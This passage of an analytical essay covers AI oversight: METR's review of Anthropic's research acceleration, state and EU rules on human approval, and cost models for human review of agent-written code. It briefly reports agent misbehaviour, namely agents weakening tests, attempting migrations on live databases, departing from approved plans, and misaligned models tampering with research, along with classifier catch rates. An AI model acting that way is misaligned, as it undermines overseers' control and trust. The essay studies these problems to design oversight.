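Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure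 were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. This matters because the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier period, not the average.

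Someone who saw only released models could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that this argument is much harder to maintain given the scores of the unreleased models METR had access to.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's employees had no consensus on AI's share. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But Brinsa observes that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

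Readers cannot check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. He and the chief executive, who make the final decisions together, are both co-founders. The company's reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to rivals and could add to the danger. Still, METR concluded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

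Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the redacted evidence. On 10 November, in an amended stock-market filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

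Anthropic based this finding on expectation, as the policy allows, so it did not have to decide whether its existing models had crossed the line in July. The announcement came five days after METR's report, which may have hastened it, but the earlier warning to investors shows that Anthropic was already close to making it.

Now that the threshold has been met, any Risk Report that covers such models and has significant redactions must go to at least one outside reviewer. Outside review had been mostly voluntary, although the Trust could request it, and the company's own officers decided when it became compulsory.

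### What three states require

State law leaves the decision to approve a model with its developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

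New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so.

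These laws rely heavily on documents the companies write. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for the California and New York laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under the California law and its safety summary under the code that accompanies the EU AI Act. A developer can therefore change part of what the law requires of it by rewriting its framework.

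An annual audit also differs from an approval gate because a developer may release several models between audits. Its usefulness will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Anthropic has already committed to a roughly annual outside review of its compliance with its policy, but the review covers only procedure. An auditor with a similar brief could confirm that the right people had signed every Risk Report without checking whether the reports were correct.

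### Could an outsider hold the gate?

The best reason to give outsiders a say is that the people who now decide have a stake in the answer. Anthropic's choice of words in August shows how this stake can matter even when nobody says anything false. An outside reviewer may also be able to gather evidence that the model being tested has not handled.

But few people can do the work. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on a single question at one company. Anthropic's reports cover four kinds of risk and appear two to four times a year. Reviewing each risk in every report as thoroughly would take four to nine people working full-time, and reviewing OpenAI or Google would take more. Money may be less of an obstacle, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

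Independent evaluators' access depends on the company's consent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gave METR's team "employee-like access" in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier, more restrictive arrangement in which the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

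Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR works in a building that also houses some AI developers' staff. By METR's own account, some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment for the November assessment, and it has twice this year published findings that Anthropic's risk reporting was inadequate or understated. These ties have therefore not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic, but outsiders can't know what a more distant reviewer would have added. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't stop a release.

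Commercial pressure would also affect an outside approver. Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival has already released a similar one.

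The argument has some force for any single company, but if every company uses it, none of them will stop. An approver who refused a model while a rival sold its equivalent would be in much the same position as FedRAMP's reviewers, who doubted a Microsoft product that agencies already depended on. Anthropic sensibly requires both its board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the case for going ahead.

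Blocking release automatically at a fixed score would be less vulnerable to this pressure than leaving the decision to an executive, who could be persuaded that a rival's launch has changed the risk. It would also free the few expert reviewers for harder cases. But the company could still raise the limit, and no limit is useful on a saturated test. Automated tests are therefore better suited to blocking a model's release than to approving it.

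An outside reviewer also needs to see the evidence before the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers may receive a Risk Report up to a week after it goes to the board, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, about five weeks after the model's release. Reviewers can be involved earlier, as METR was when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September.

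Even approval before public release comes too late for some of these risks, which begin as soon as employees start using the model. A misaligned model can tamper with research, and automation can speed that research up. When Anthropic determines that an internal model significantly raises either risk, its policy allows 30 days to publish an analysis. In that time, the model may already be helping to train its successor.

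## What does the law require of a human approver?

US state laws on frontier AI leave the approval of a model to its developer. European law is more specific about what a human approver must be able to do, but it mainly covers decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, and rarely covers the approval of code. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, doesn't require anyone to read a pull request, because it excludes testing and development before a system goes on sale or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

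Suppose a program scores loan applications, and a bank employee confirms or overturns the 400 refusals it recommends each day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds for each. Whether the law treats those decisions as hers depends on which rule applies.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. It distinguishes the provider, which makes the system, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

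Article 14 then lists five things that the person overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the loan reviewer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | She knows that scores are unreliable for recent immigrants, and can see if refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training explains that she may accept scores too readily |
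| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score estimates the chance of repayment |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | She can grant a loan that the program would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the day's refusals if the scores look wrong |

Even if the bank provided all of this, she could still confirm 400 refusals without reading them. Article 14 sets no catch rate, minimum time per decision or maximum workload. The clause on automation bias is particularly weak, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it. A regulator could still argue that nobody can oversee a credit system "effectively" in 72 seconds per case.

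*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that a requirement for effective oversight is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether the reviewer would press it at the right moment takes an experiment.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's explanatory text, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. If our reviewer checked 400 matches a day instead of loans, the second check would raise the total work from 8 hours to 16. Two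 colleagues looking at the same blurred image may also make the same mistake.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or deportation.

### Who assesses the system, and from when

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Some systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have approved for this work. The table follows the 2024 rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*. The 2026 amendments changed parts of that article, so providers need to check the details against the amended law.

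| Type of system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider may do so if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever existing product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

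The company that makes the loan-scoring program would therefore judge for itself whether people can oversee it effectively. When a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a public regulator does it instead of the notified body. Neither kind of assessment can establish how many cases a bank will later give each reviewer.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider defined and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices, except that for most listed uses no outside body approves the provider's plan.

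The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Until December 2027, the AI Act will not require the bank to have anyone oversee its loan program.

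The Omnibus may also narrow Article 14 for some regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit the Act's requirements there.

### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the loan reviewer's work. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

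In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made it harder to argue that a human signature takes a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

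The CJEU held that the score itself could be the decision. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", so the score played the determining role. The CJEU also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't have the information. The judgment treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the affected person never invokes it.

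Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores. The CJEU gave no percentage at which advice becomes a decision. Its argument about the gap also concerned a case with three parties, so the ruling may apply less directly to a bank that calculates its own scores and could explain them itself.

If the loan reviewer gets her scores from an outside agency and confirms nearly every refusal, the agency's score may legally be the decision. The CJEU's test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Her rate of agreement alone doesn't prove that it does, since she could study every file and agree because the scores are accurate. To show that she reached her own conclusions, the bank would need records of her reasons, which she has little time to write.

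Removing people from decisions altogether can lead to large fines. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically and not telling drivers enough about the process, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case covered events from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's system suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when low ratings persisted. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed. The case doesn't show how careful a review would have had to be, because the authority found that the decisions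 were fully automated.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whether a decision meets this test depends on what the person did beyond signing it off.

Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift, effective 5 February 2026, from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK company can generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

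The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, interprets the test for meaningful involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, a reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, and should have the power and authority to change it. She should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind each decision. Spot checks aren't enough, and neither is having designed the system. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations that define which cases count as meaningful involvement.

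The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to hiring. Most employers the regulator spoke to believed that their managers, not their software, were choosing candidates. In one case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click.

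Suppose the loan reviewer reads 40 of her 400 files properly and glances at the rest. Under the draft guidance, the other 360 decisions are solely automated, and the bank owes those applicants the safeguards. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 400 files need about 67 hours of work, so the bank would have to employ at least eight more reviewers or acknowledge that it has automated the decisions and spend the money on explanations and appeals. A UK bank therefore has less reason to keep a token reviewer than an EU bank, which may need one in order to argue that the prohibition doesn't apply.

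The test is much looser for the UK's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule even if the reviewer never used that opportunity.

Under the ICO's draft, some automated steps do not count as decisions. A shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and the software only applies it. The same is probably true of paying every refund below $200. Freezing a customer's account because a model flags possible fraud would count as a decision, and it could have serious consequences for the customer.

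### Green's case against requiring oversight

Laws that require human oversight may do harm if the oversight doesn't work. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument about public agencies:

1. Governments accept the use of risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if the person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
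3. Research suggests that people often can't. They accept bad advice, and they also override good advice.
4. The requirement therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

The third premise is too strong if it means that people can never do the job, since human catch rates in the experiments on AI agents ranged from about 14% to 76%. But Green needs only the weaker claim that lawmakers can't assume oversight works, and such a wide range supports it. Workload is part of the problem. In remarks quoted in Hindi's *Green* (2025), Green observes that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

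The fourth premise is harder to test because it concerns how institutions behave. The ICO's hiring study gives it some support, although the study covers private employers. These employers cited their managers' involvement as evidence that the software only supported decisions, but the managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates. An employer who believed the software played only a supporting role had no reason to offer rejected candidates the safeguards for automated decisions.

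Green proposes instead that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval. Under a similar rule, the bank would have to measure how many wrongful refusals its reviewer catches at 400 files a day before relying on her as a safeguard.

One argument for human review is that a reviewer does more than catch errors. An applicant can tell her that he missed three payments because he was in hospital, and a court can ask for her reasons. This is a good argument for a reviewer who talks to applicants, but not for one who has 72 seconds and sees only a score.

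Institutions can also fail. FedRAMP authorised Microsoft's cloud service even though its own reviewers lacked confidence in the service. An agency that wants to use an algorithm could also commission a study designed to favour it. Public review makes this harder, but only if outsiders have the time and expertise to examine the evidence.

Green's approach could also delay an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist. A limited trial would reduce the harm from that delay and produce some of the evidence he wants. Article 14 partly matches his position because it requires oversight to be effective, but its text doesn't require the provider to measure how well people perform.

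### The moral crumple zone

Green worries that a human overseer can shield an institution from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

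One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone hides how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

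The loan reviewer is in a similar position. The bank sets her workload and the software company designs the score, but her name is on the refusal. Her training could count against her, because the bank could show it had warned her about automation bias. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if the technology causes harm, how closely a person followed the instructions will matter.

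The AI Act places its main duties on providers and deployers, and data protection law places them on the organisation, which is why Uber was fined rather than one of its employees. The approver could still lose her job. A fair inquiry would establish what she could have noticed and changed in the time she had. If a file contained a clear warning and she had time to read it, she would deserve some of the blame.

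### Liability for code that nobody has read

StrongDM forbids human code review, so it has no reviewer to blame for an error. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers who would be liable if a subtle error caused the company's security software to fail. It could be the engineers who designed the process, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. According to the article, no regulatory framework addresses this way of making software.

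Some liability rules don't depend on how a company made its product. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defects, even if nobody was careless. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person would have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that someone should have read the code. The directive protects individuals, so it would not compensate StrongDM's business customers for lost profits.

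Those customers depend mainly on their contracts. Software companies have long sold their products "as is", with strict limits on liability, and the Stanford article notes that the same wording now covers code no person has examined. A vendor could instead guarantee a minimum satisfaction score or a list of tested scenarios, but the article reports that none has done so yet, because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the guarantee as an extra liability.

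Customers would also struggle to judge how far to trust such a guarantee. A vendor can truthfully report that agents wrote the code, other agents tested it, and the result exceeded the company's threshold. No industry standard establishes whether that threshold is high enough, or whether the two sets of agents tend to miss the same errors.

The lack of human review matters more if a customer has to prove negligence. The customer could argue that a careful security company would have someone read its code. StrongDM could reply that its tests work better than human reviewers, but its published account includes no defect rate to support this.

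Adding a hurried reviewer would not solve this problem. A reviewer who approves 300 pull requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Her name would make the approvals traceable, but she could not have examined most of the code closely. If the company advertised its software as "human-reviewed", it might also be misleading customers. The Stanford article notes that deceptive marketing has been a focus of Federal Trade Commission enforcement.

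## Which decisions should people keep?

A reviewer with 96 seconds for each pull request can catch very little, so a company has to choose which decisions she should spend time on. For routine changes, it can compare the cost of a review with the loss that review is expected to prevent. But the company can't use that comparison to decide who should define the product, waive a rule or accept a risk that falls on other people.

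### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the share of changes that are harmful, a the share of those that automated checks catch, and h the share of the remaining harmful changes that a human reviewer catches. L is the loss from one harmful change, and c is the cost of one review. If we ignore false blocks, a review pays for itself when

p(1 − a)hL > c

Suppose that 1% of the payments service's changes are harmful, automated checks catch 90% of those, and a review costs $50. These figures and the losses below are illustrative. One change in 1,000 is then harmful and missed by the checks. If a bad refund limit costs $200,000, the reviewer could prevent an average loss of $200 per change. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the missed harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did, saves $27 of that. Catching 60%, close to the rate in Yan's experiment, saves $120.

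| Loss from one harmful change | Value of a review if h = 13.6% | Value of a review if h = 60% | Does a $50 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0.68 | $3 | No |
| $200,000 | $27 | $120 | Only with the better reviewer |
| $10 million | $1,360 | $6,000 | Yes |

For a loss of $5,000, even a perfect reviewer would save only $5. For losses between about $83,000 and $368,000, whether a person should keep the decision depends on how good the reviewer is.

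The 13.6% is probably too high here, because h covers only the harmful changes that automated checks have missed. Anthropic's testers stopped 5% of the commands that its classifier allowed. At that rate, reviewing a $200,000 risk is worth about $10, and L would have to be close to $1 million for the review to pay for itself.

Simpler versions of the rule leave out the reviewer's mistakes. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the standard model, which dates from 1977 and recommends a review whenever the chance of a fault exceeds c/L. In the $200,000 example, c/L is 0.025% and the chance of a fault is 0.1%, so the model recommends a review. But it assumes that the review prevents the whole loss. If the reviewer catches only a share h of faults, the threshold rises to c/(hL). With h at 13.6%, that is 0.18%, and a review is no longer recommended. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests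 when companies can rely on AI agents, also found that the assumed quality of human review, not the agents' ability, determined how much reliability was achievable.

Reviewers can also add errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version of the rule for people who correct data that software has read from documents. If 0.1% of entries are wrong before review and 0.2% are wrong afterwards, the review isn't worth doing, however little it costs.

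False blocks and delays raise the cost of review. Suppose the better reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless changes, at a cost of $600 each. That adds about $30 per review, and waiting for her adds another $20, bringing the full cost to $100. Her review of the $200,000 risk is still worthwhile, but the gain falls from $70 to $20. If waiting costs $50, the review loses money.

Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers get busier. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue in which the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewers' time already in use. When u rises from 50% to 90%, the wait becomes nine times as long, other things being equal. Reviewing the $5,000 changes therefore delays review of the $10 million ones.

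In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, busy reviewers also have good reason to check less. When they made risky drafts more common in one calculation, the queue grew longer, and the chance of error at which a draft was worth checking rose from about 11% to 33%. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it means a company can't fix poor scrutiny just by telling people to concentrate.

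### What the calculation leaves out

The rule treats a $10 million loss as fifty times as bad as a $200,000 one, but for a company with $8 million in the bank, the larger loss would end the business. Some losses, such as a patient's death, have no sensible price. The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If L includes only the company's own fraud losses, it leaves out the harm to a customer who can't pay her rent because the service wrongly held her refund.

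Nobody knows p, the probability of harm, for a new kind of change. If it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the better reviewer's check of a $200,000 risk is worth anywhere from $12 to $1,200. The automated catch rate is uncertain too. A company can have people review the first changes of a new kind while it builds up a record, but it may need many of them, because even after 30 harmless changes in a row, the true rate of harm could still be nearly 10%.

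Catch rates don't apply to decisions that have no error to catch, such as how much fraud to accept in return for faster refunds. Adding up gains and losses also hides who receives them. The company gains from a faster release, while customers may bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. An employee's approval of the release doesn't mean that customers consent. Telling customers about the risk and giving them a way to object would respect their interests better.

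Someone has to answer for the result, but that person doesn't have to read every change. For example, the head of payments risk can fairly answer for a whole class of changes if she set the limits for that class and can stop those changes.

These omissions are reasons to give people authority over some decisions, but they don't make anyone better at finding faults in code. Six decisions are good candidates for human authority: the specification and its acceptance criteria, changes to the checks, exceptions, irreversible or far-reaching releases, the acceptance of residual risk, and the power to stop.

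### Deciding what the product should do

Automated checks may not reveal gaps in a specification, such as the missing daily cap. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for companies whose agents write much of their code, lets Claude draft the specification but requires the product owner, the person responsible for what the product does, to decide whether to build from it. The product owner first works through any concerns Claude has flagged.

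The acceptance criteria, which state what the finished product must do for the company to accept it, are part of the same decision. One criterion might be "A customer who makes ten claims of $199 in a day gets one automatic refund." The head of customer support can judge that criterion without reading any code.

A harder case is a change that no person requested. In the playbook's maintenance stage, a monitoring agent can detect a fault, write the request and send it through design, building and testing. A program or a second agent decides whether each stage's output continues or goes to a person. Anthropic also has an employee sort through the agent's findings, but doesn't make clear whether a person still accepts each specification. A reasonable rule would let the agent restore behaviour that an approved specification already requires, but require it to ask a person before introducing anything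 new.

People often learn what they want only by using a product, and an agent that has read every complaint may predict customers' wishes better than the product owner does. Critics of advance approval can raise both points, and they are good reasons to run quick trials and let agents propose specifications. But even when it's clear that customers want faster refunds, someone still has to decide how much fraud the company should pay for.

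### Changing the checks and granting exceptions

Under the cost rule, there is a strong reason for people to review edits to the checks themselves. If an edit lowers the automated catch rate from 90% to 80%, and L is $200,000, the average loss from problems the checks miss doubles from $200 to $400 per change. The extra $200 per change adds up to $200,000 over the next 1,000 changes. If one edit in 100 does this, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of such edits saves an average of $272 per review.

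Most new features need new tests, so requiring people to approve every edit to a test would bring back human review of almost everything. Anthropic suggests stopping agents from editing test files while they fix a bug, because an agent could otherwise weaken the test that exposes it. For new features, a program could let an agent add tests freely but require a person to review any edit that deletes a test, loosens a threshold or changes who must approve a release.

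In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) warn that human approval of pipeline changes can slow development and become less effective when people approve too often. One alternative they describe is to keep security rules where the agent can't change them and automatically reject any pipeline edit that breaks them. People would then approve changes to the rules, which should be much rarer. But they consider checking pipeline edits against such rules an unsolved problem, so people still have to judge the edits that the rules don't clearly cover.

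A request for an exception may mean that a rule doesn't fit the case, or only that someone finds it inconvenient. The rule can't be used to tell which, so a person should decide, and it should be someone other than the requester, who usually benefits from approval.

Requiring human approval becomes difficult when a company is attacked while the approver is asleep. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer and, if nobody replies in time, defaulting to a safe option, usually blocking the action. Blocking is the right default for a request to delete records, but blocking a security patch leaves open the vulnerability the attackers are using. People should decide in advance which emergency actions can go ahead without their approval.

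Anthropic complains that exceptions still wait for committees that meet weekly or monthly. A company could instead let one person on duty decide, and set an expiry date for every exception so that none becomes permanent by neglect. If the same exception keeps coming up, the company should change the rule.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A $50 review is worth paying for when a mistake could cost $10 million, even if the reviewer often misses problems. This helps to explain why Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' low catch rate. Anthropic's records of agent misbehaviour include attempted migrations, or changes to how data is stored, on a live production database.

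*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. This appears to remove the classifier when the stakes are highest. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so he would have to catch more than that by himself to do better. Keeping the classifier and adding his own review would be safer.

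The size of a decision doesn't always indicate how easily it can be reversed. Vorwerck also describes a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Such a message may be trivial, but the sender can't undo it once the recipient has read it. A company should therefore ask what harm would remain after reversing a change, such as refunds already paid.

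A staged release may protect customers better than a reviewer would, which is the best argument against relying on a reviewer here. Suppose a faulty release to every customer would cost $10 million, and a release to 1% of them would cost $100,000. If the fault shows up at the first stage and the company stops there, the average loss from faults that automated checks miss falls from $10,000 per change to $100. That saves $9,900 per change, while a reviewer who catches 60% of these faults would save $6,000 on a full release. But staging does little about a fault that takes months to appear, and it can't undo the leak of a password. People should first look for ways to make a release smaller or reversible, and give their closest attention to releases where neither is possible.

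### Accepting the risk that remains

Anthropic lets an agent prepare a production release, but a named release manager must authorise it and so accept the residual risk. This keeps the decision with someone who can explain it to those affected and change course if it turns out badly.

A company that releases hundreds of changes a day can't ask its head of payments risk to weigh each one. She could instead accept a total expected loss for each month. If each change carries an average remaining loss of $200, a monthly budget of $20,000 would cover 100 changes, and a program could release changes until the budget ran out. She would need to revisit the estimate whenever actual losses ran above it, because with a wrong value of p, the budget could allow more loss than she had accepted.

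As with AI models, a fixed limit holds up better under commercial pressure than a person's judgment does, but a company can use both. The head of payments risk sets the limit before she knows which launch will depend on it, a program enforces it, and a second person has to agree before anyone raises it. She can still refuse a release that falls within the limit.

### The power to stop

People need a way to halt a release even when all the automated checks pass, because any estimate behind it may be wrong and a mistaken stop usually does less harm than letting a harmful release continue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that overseers have the authority to stop an agent, pause its work, take away its access to tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect.

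Stopping an automated process can also be dangerous. If an engineer halts a database migration halfway, some customers' records may be in the old format and others in the new, and the service may be unable to read either reliably. In such cases, the power to stop is useful only if the company has a tested way to undo the change. Anthropic advises that companies rehearse reversing a release more than any other procedure in the pipeline.

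People also react to alarms more slowly than software does, so they should share this power with it. Under one scheme in the playbook, an agent may investigate when a measure such as the error rate moves two standard deviations from normal. At three, it may propose a fix for review or start a recovery procedure that people have already approved. Restarting after a serious failure is better left to a person, because someone has to judge whether the cause is gone.

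### Approving a plan instead of each command

An agent's plan describes the changes it intends to make before it starts, so a person can make several of these decisions with one approval. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than they reject single commands.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how one approval could cover all the actions needed to carry out a decision, while anything beyond that decision's scope would require a new request. For the refund change, the plan might cover the new limit, the daily cap and the message customers see. The agent could then run forty commands without asking, but would have to ask before changing the threshold for fraud alerts. It may need to explore the system before it can write a plan, so a person could first authorise a limited search.

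Plan review can become careless too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans or limiting the time they spent on them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it later. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". A plan can also look complete while omitting an important fact. One interviewee's agent had proposed an impossible design because it missed a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki.

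Felder and colleagues built a tool that shows the evidence for each assumption in a coding agent's plan, highlights unusual choices, and shows how to test the result. Sixteen developers used both this tool and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the new tool, they commented more on how the software should behave and how to verify it, and they reported feeling more in control, but their reviews took longer. The researchers did not plant dangerous steps in the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tool helps people catch more of them.

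Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs in which agents often departed from their plans, and poor plans led to worse results than no plan. Anthropic recommends checking the finished code against the approved plan, and updating the plan whenever the work departs from it. But if the agent can update the plan without approval, the plan will always match the code, and the check won't catch any departures. A person should approve any departure that gives the agent more scope, such as permission to change a fraud alert.

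### How current schemes sort decisions

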